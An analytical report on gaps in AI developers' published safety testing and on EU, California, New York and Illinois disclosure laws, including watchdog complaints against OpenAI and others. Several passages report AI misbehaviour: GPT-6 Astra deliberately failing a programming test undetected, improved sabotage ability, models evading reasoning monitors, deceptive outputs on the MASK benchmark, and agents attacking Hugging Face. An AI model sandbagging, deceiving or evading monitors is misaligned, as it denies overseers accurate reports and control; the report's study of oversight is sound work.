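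By 2026 Google was stating more clearly which test results it had reused from earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) explains that Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most capable model, and found it below every critical level of danger. Google judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash was not materially more capable in those areas, so it relied on the older results. It ran more hacking tests because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold for hacking.

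The Gemini 3.5 Flash card doesn't name the hacking tests or give their scores. It also doesn't describe the assessments behind its comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those assessments matter because the card says the model "excels at agents and coding", skills that are useful for automating AI research, and Google reports no new test in that area. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on results from Gemini 3 Pro, with the simpler argument that the new model was less capable. The Decoder reported that Google had not yet released Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, so there was no card to publish for it.

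By September 2026, critics were also citing California's AI safety law. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Which dangers the reports cover

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades also reflect military contracts, the treatment of whistleblowers and other matters, so they are a poor measure of what the companies' safety reports cover. The evidence sheets given to the experts are more useful here because they record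 which dangers each company covered in the report on its flagship model.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tasks omitted | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
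| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
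| Mistral, Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Of the 45 cells, 21 are marked "not mentioned", and 18 of those belong to the last four companies. Meta has improved most. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found nothing on automated AI research or misalignment in Meta's report on Llama 4.

OpenAI's one gap is the missing manipulation test for GPT-5.5. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the dangers it would assess before a release, which suggests that it never planned such a test. No comparable announcement explains why xAI left out automated AI research for two models in a row.

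A "yes" in the table can mean very different amounts of testing. For hacking, xAI reported two public benchmarks, while OpenAI reported four sets of its own tests and work by three outside groups. Z.ai published GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented it as a measure of the model's ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

The institute sometimes draws firmer conclusions than its evidence allows. It says that no company tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic listed the kinds of biology tests it used for Claude Opus 4.7, and uplift trials weren't among them, although it had run some for Opus 4.6. For the other eight companies, the only evidence is that they didn't mention a trial. The institute acknowledges elsewhere that poor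 transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

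Companies may have tested many of those models privately. The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. If the 857 include many minor variants, supporters of proportionate testing wouldn't expect separate results for each one. But they would expect the company to briefly explain why it gave none, and a model with such an explanation would presumably not be among the 813 with no disclosure.

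Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. It includes recent models from xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot, so some document exists for each of them, though it may contain few safety results. Readers can use the collection to compare reports but not to measure how often reports are missing, because it leaves out models such as GPT-4.1.

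### How well reports describe their tests

A report can cover a danger but describe the test too briefly for readers to interpret the score. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* assessed the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the report met each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

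Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully, but no single test description came close to meeting that many. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological weapons. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The researchers scored Google on its fuller June report, so the extra three months hadn't produced the most detailed account.

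None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

Missing details can change how readers interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. OpenAI used an easier, multiple-choice version of a virology test and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's results did not show.

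STREAM covers only reported tests, so these findings can't show whether a company left out a whole test. The researchers also chose some of the most detailed reports of their time and excluded companies that had published too little to compare. A study of this kind can't assess companies that don't publish, but the Future of Life Institute's index gives them low grades.

### Why page counts don't measure coverage

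A comparison from July 2026 put the card for Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages, GPT-5.6's at 77 and Gemini 3's at 26. These documents differ in scope, so their lengths don't show which company was most open. Anthropic's card covers two models and many topics besides safety. Google DeepMind's 26-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) deals only with severe risks, and Google put other safety results in the model card.

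Google also splits information between cards for successive models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on the model's known limitations, and that card refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. Readers who count only the newest card will understate what Google has published, but if they count all three, they will treat old results as new.

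Longer cards often cover new subjects as well as more safety tests. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing consultancy, found six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The later card includes a psychologist's analysis and the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt. These may be worth publishing, but a reader can't learn from them whether Anthropic skipped a biology test.

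A model card's length has little bearing on how much Google discloses about testing, as two of its shortest cards show. The April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages and didn't mention the company's safety framework. The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has seven pages, and Google uses two short paragraphs to disclose that it reused earlier results on dangerous capabilities and where it ran new tests.

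### Whether faster releases explain the gaps

Bankston blamed the gaps on companies "releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also told Fortune that the pressure to be first had grown. That pressure plausibly explains late reports, since staff busy with a launch may have to write the report afterwards, but it doesn't explain well why some reports never appear. OpenAI didn't plan one for GPT-4.1, and Chinese companies have had years to report on their older models.

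A lack of time also doesn't fit Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro very well. If Google had finished its safety tests before the launch, as its spokesperson said, it only had to write the report, and six pages shouldn't take three weeks. Google seems at least as likely to have decided to publish later.

Companies can release models often and still publish reports. The Free Systems collection has nine OpenAI cards from April 2025 to September 2026, about one every two months, and seven Anthropic cards from April to September 2026. But the collection leaves out releases without a card, so it can't show that these companies reported on every release.

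Speed may have more effect on how complete a report is. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1, with a system card that relied on the previous two cards. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks and published much fuller results for it than for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed within a month. Haste could explain the thinner reports in both cases, but the proportionate-testing view explains them equally well, because GPT-5.2 was an update and Sol and Luna were smaller models.

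Researchers would need a list of all releases, including those without a report, to tell whether the pace of releases or company policy explains the gaps in reporting. For each release, they would record the time since the company's previous release, the delay before the report, and the share of expected tests whose status the report gives. If pace is the cause, a company's reports should be later or less complete after short intervals than after long ones, even when the models are of similar importance. If policy is the cause, the gaps should occur mainly in releases with labels such as "preview", "Pro" and "not a frontier model", regardless of the time since the previous release.

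The reasons companies have given so far for late, partial or missing reports are all about policy. That is weak evidence, since a company would rather call a model experimental than admit that it ran out of time. A developer could show whether policy or lack of time was the reason for its own releases by publishing the dates when it finished its last safety test and when it finished writing the report.

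## What laws require developers to say about their testing

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all regulate the safety of the most powerful AI models, but none requires a developer to list the tests it planned but did not run. Their laws do turn some of the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 into legal duties. The EU's rules call for detailed information about testing, most of which goes only to a regulator, while the state laws call for a short public summary.

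All four laws define the models they cover largely by computing power, so OpenAI's excuse that GPT-4.1 needed no report because better models existed would not work under them. In the three states, a frontier model is any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however it compares with other models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds either threshold, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. A small model such as GPT-6 Luna might fall below the states' threshold.

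### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, document adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

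A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report can't contain redactions unless national security law requires them. It must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how staff ran and scored each test and how they drew out the model's abilities. The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, staff can't pick flattering ones. A regulator who reads them might also notice a broken grader or a model that keeps refusing to answer.

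The word "all" makes this duty much stronger than any voluntary promise described so far. A company that ran nine relevant tests couldn't report only eight, though it makes the first judgement about which tests are relevant. The duty still covers only tests that took place.

The Code limits what a company can leave out of its plans. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must run evaluations for each, in all relevant media and with software similar to that of the intended products. OpenAI's public report on GPT-5.5 didn't mention manipulation, but OpenAI has signed the Code, so the Model Report it gives the regulator should cover the subject. A risk missing from a public report may therefore still appear in the regulator's version.

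The company must describe the versions of the model it sells and compare test scores across versions. These disclosures should usually show when a result comes from another checkpoint, although the Code does not separately require the company to name the exact checkpoint for each score.

Changes after launch can also require an updated report. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and new uses in other software. If a deliberate change of this kind seriously undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk, the company must update its assessment and report before releasing the change. A "Pro" version or an agent like dots could meet that condition even if the model's weights stay the same.

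The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. Google took about 15 business days to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Code, the AI Office would have had Google's reasons from the start.

The public may see very little of this. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

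Two records could show the AI Office that a company had dropped a test. At least once a year, the company must assess how well it has followed its own safety framework, including any departures and the reasons for them. It must also record the "key decisions" in its risk assessment, which arguably include cancelling a major test, and provide that record on request. But the Code doesn't explicitly require the company to send the yearly assessment to the AI Office, so officials may have to know what to ask for.

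### Relying on a "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code largely allows for proportionate testing. Companies needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and they can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. They make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological risks but not for hacking.

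The older model, called the safe reference model, must have been through a full assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
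- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The exception for models released before July 2025 is generous enough that GPT-4.1 could meet the first requirement for a reference model, even though OpenAI never published a safety report for it. The exception matters less each year, because new flagship models easily outscore such old ones.

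The benchmark condition is hard to apply because scores vary by chance. Suppose a company compares two equally able models on four independent benchmarks. The new model has a 50% chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so it has only a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of not scoring higher on any of them. The company can ignore increases up to some tolerance, but a larger tolerance makes it easier for a stronger model to qualify. The next table gives both the tolerance and the new model's true advantage in standard errors of the difference between two scores.

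| Increase the company ignores | Chance of qualifying if the models are equal | Chance if the new model is better by one standard error on every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| One standard error | 50% | 6% |
| Two standard errors | 91% | 50% |

The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which suggests a low tolerance. Larger tests would help with both problems by shrinking the standard error, but these benchmarks are meant to be lightweight.

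OpenAI exempted GPT-6 Luna from the hardest biology tests because it scored lower than an older model, a reason similar to the benchmark condition. But under the Code, testing teams should have the resources to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Luna's scores were published without an adjustment for refusals, so they would be a weak basis for the comparison. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used this rule for Luna.

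If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still justify to the AI Office its comparison with an older model, but the public may not learn that it relied on one.

### Outside evaluators and their time

A signatory must have independent outside evaluators test a model unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than another model, or the signatory couldn't find qualified evaluators. To rely on the second exception, the signatory must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

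If no outside evaluator took part, the Model Report has to explain which exception applied. This is the European Commission's clearest rule on disclosing something that didn't happen. Nothing in the Code would prevent a similar rule for internal tests.

Evaluators must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models' developers have signed the Code. These short periods aren't enough to show a breach, because other evaluators may have had longer and some tests need less time, but the companies should have to explain them.

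The Code requires the Model Report to describe the access and resources, including time, that internal and external testers received. A company can instead arrange for external evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office, which would prevent the company from overstating how much time they had. The company must also explain how it decided to release the model and whether the external findings influenced that decision, information that system cards almost never include.

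After release, the company has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. By contrast, the contract extracts OpenAI has published for outside testing require evaluators to submit publications to OpenAI for approval.

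### Signatories and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the EU code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers testing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

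Signing doesn't guarantee that the public will see any test results, as the blanks for Mistral's Large 3 in the Future of Life Institute's comparison show. Mistral may have reported to the AI Office or concluded that the model didn't pose systemic risk.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

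OpenAI launched Astra a month after these powers took effect. Because companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential, outsiders might not learn whether officials had asked for a missing test result. A published fine would be easier to notice than a private request that led a company to run another test.

### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and the report can be part of a system card. For most developers, the report only has to give the release date, intended uses, supported languages, types of output, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A developer doesn't have to name the languages or types of input it tested.

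Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they conducted under their safety frameworks
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps they took to follow the framework

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with biological or similar weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, so a company could comply with SB 53 without testing for it.

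The summary rules have the same limit as the White House pledge of 2023. A company must summarise the assessments it made, but it doesn't have to list the individual tests, identify the checkpoint tested or say how many days the testing took. It could describe "the extent" of outside involvement in one sentence that names two evaluators, without mentioning that one of them had three days.

SB 53 bars a company from publishing its report weeks after launch. The report is due as soon as the company makes a model available for others to use, and the only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could no longer avoid the deadline by calling a widely available model a "preview".

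But SB 53 requires a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified version", and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. A company could decide that extra computing power doesn't qualify, and so publish no new report for a Pro version. A new product built on an unchanged model would probably need no new report either. The EU's list of changes covers both situations more directly.

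Companies can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule covers only what a company cuts from a document, so it doesn't require the company to tell readers about an abandoned test that staff never wrote about.

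Two other rules could expose a missing test. Companies can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, if they are large, about how they follow their frameworks. A statement that a model had passed every required test would be false if three of them never ran, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A card that listed eight passes and nothing else would be a harder case. Each line would be true, so a court would have to decide whether the selection was misleading.

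A large developer also breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. If the framework promises a biology test for every new model, skipping that test could lead to a penalty, even though the law doesn't require the company to announce that it did so. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI rely on such commitments. Staff who assess serious risks may be the only people outside management who know about an abandoned test. They can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

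This rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is harder to break than a promise to run six named tests. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders can then see when a company drops a specific promise, but the state can't force the company to restore it.

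Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. The California State Assembly described a draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of a company's internal use of its models confidential, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Large companies send summaries of those assessments to a state emergency office, normally every three months. A summary might cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, but the public would not see that summary.

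Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only from a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. The EU's limit, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million for the same company. Penalties for several SB 53 violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Even so, the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a company of that size to delay a launch for a week to finish its tests.

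### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions almost word for word, so it has the same gaps on tests that weren't run, testing time and model versions.

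A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk, words that California's version doesn't include. That might produce more specific promises about testing, but the framework must cover the same subjects. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for each later one.

The RAISE Act doesn't require companies to keep a log of their tests. The only testing records it mentions are the unredacted versions of published documents, which companies must keep for five years. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, but its listed contents concern owners, addresses and contacts. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections that the final version lacks.

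New York's most promising difference is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to carry out the law. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require a table showing the status of each planned test, without a new law. The wording is broad, though a company might argue that such a rule went beyond the law's purpose.

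### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

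The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must describe any material departures from the rules and give the reasons for them. The rules require a company to follow its own framework, so if staff skipped a test the company had promised there, and the omission was material, the auditor should report it.

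The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois could then become the first of the three states where the public learns from a legally required document that a planned test never ran. But if a company released a model just after one audit, readers could wait about a year for the next audit and another month for the report.

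Because the audit checks a company against its own commitments, if staff planned twelve tests but the framework mentioned only five, the other seven might also fall outside the auditor's task. SB 315 has no explicit rule that companies must log planned tests, so the auditor may have no record of the plan to inspect. The company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it offers the model plus five years, but that rule doesn't cover the raw test records behind the report.

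Illinois otherwise follows California's transparency report requirements, but it also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". If they all used the same fields, researchers could compare releases automatically and notice when a developer stopped reporting a test. The law doesn't specify the fields, so each company could choose its own.

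Law firms disagree about when parts of the Illinois law take effect. Wilson Sonsini puts most of the law in 2027 and only the framework and audit rules in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reports in 2028 as well. The text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, because the clause on transparency reports has no later date. But the summaries required in those reports cover assessments under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. California already requires large developers to have such a framework, so the delay should make little difference to them.

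The penalties match New York's, and failing to arrange an audit is itself a violation. A federal law could eventually replace these duties. Illinois will let companies comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

### The laws side by side

| Question | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
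| Which tests did the developer run? | All results relevant to systemic risk | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Which planned tests did it not run? | No list; must explain a lack of outside evaluators | No | No | No list; auditor reports material departures from the framework |
| How long did testing take? | Yes, as part of the resources given to testers | No | No | No |
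| Which version did it test? | Partly, through comparisons between versions | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Who sees the answer? | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The public | The public | The public; an auditor sees more |
| What must the developer keep? | Descriptions and results of evaluations, for at least 10 years | Unredacted reports, for five years | Unredacted reports, for five years | Unredacted reports, for five years; audit reports for longer |
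| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| When do the testing rules apply? | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Reports from 2027, audits from 2028 |

The company that planned twelve tests, ran nine and reported eight would have to give the ninth result to the AI Office if it was relevant to a systemic risk. In the three states, the result should affect the published summary if the test was part of an assessment under the framework. But the company could summarise all nine tests in one sentence about overall risk, and readers wouldn't know that one had gone badly.

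The three tests that never ran would be harder to find. If the company had promised them in its framework, it would have broken its own rules. The states can penalise that, and an Illinois auditor should report it. In the EU, the yearly framework assessment should record the departure. If the framework did not mention the tests, the company could probably leave them out of its public report in all four places without breaking a specific disclosure rule.

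Lawmakers could close most of this gap with a short clause. California already requires companies to summarise "other steps taken" to follow their frameworks, and it could also require them to summarise the steps they planned but did not take, and explain why. The clause would work best if companies also had to file a dated test plan before testing began.

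## How California's law has been tested against missing assessments

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a developer can break the law by not carrying out an assessment it promised there. It can also break the law by withholding a result that it promised in the framework to publish.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules in February 2026 and again in September. OpenAI denies both accusations, and both disputes depend on the meaning of a few words in its frameworks.

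### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safeguards against a model that deceives staff, sabotages research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the group's view that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

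OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that it could seem to require these safeguards whenever OpenAI uses a model with High hacking capability internally. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when such a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

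OpenAI could not easily argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the card that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use. Its defence therefore depends on the model's lack of autonomy, which OpenAI had not tested directly. According to the card, OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The only proxy named is TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the card gives neither a score nor a danger threshold for it. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the proxy results.

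Other results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The American testing body CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on one of OpenAI's AI research tests and slightly worse on the other. Apollo Research found that it was much better at sabotage than earlier models, though only in short tasks. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

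OpenAI also used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out. It didn't do the same for autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy too, it would have needed either the safeguards or a test good enough to rule autonomy out.

The dispute resumed in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. The attack involved other models, so it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

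### The missing risk tiers

The September complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designated in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. That designation probably makes it harder to base an SB 53 complaint on a promise that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework.

The new framework covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into risk tiers from 1 to 3. Forlini reported in September that OpenAI had given no tiers in its cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations, and its main concern was the lack of a published loss-of-control assessment.

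The next table compares the framework with what OpenAI published about Astra.

| Risk | What the framework sets out | Closest rating for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three tiers; the highest covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers; the middle one covers meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats | High, for biology |
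| Harmful manipulation | No defined tiers; approach "remains exploratory" | None |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, exploratory except for AI self-improvement | Below High for AI self-improvement; no overall rating |

For hacking and biology, the missing tiers are mostly a difference in naming. The framework's definition of tier 2 for hacking closely follows OpenAI's definition of High, so readers can guess that Critical corresponds to tier 3. For manipulation, OpenAI had no defined tier to report. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before it.

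The main gap concerns loss of control. A model is in tier 2 if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning. The Astra card includes relevant evidence, such as the programming test that Astra failed on purpose without being caught. A single test in which Astra was following instructions doesn't put it in tier 2, but readers can't see how OpenAI weighed the result.

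The framework commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting", but it does not promise to publish the tier itself. Fortune also reported that each tier commits OpenAI to particular protections, but the tier tables list only abilities and examples. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" protections.

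The complaint is stronger on loss of control, because OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from it. If OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53's reporting duty seems to require it to publish a summary. If it made no estimate, it didn't follow the process it described, unless it can show that an estimate was impracticable. OpenAI could reply that the tests of obedience and honesty in the card are the summary, but then it should label them that way.

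OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. That explains why the cards use High and Critical instead of numbered tiers, but it doesn't account for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess.

### Complaints about other companies

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about three of OpenAI's competitors. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

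The complaint about Google comes closest to describing a missing assessment. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model, but extra computing power might explain part of the jump. Either way, users had the update before they could read any results from the further tests.

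xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule: the company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this could not have broken it. But anyone could see the conflict, because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

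Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding protections to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company with this arrangement can break detailed commitments in its voluntary policy without violating SB 53.

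### What California has done since

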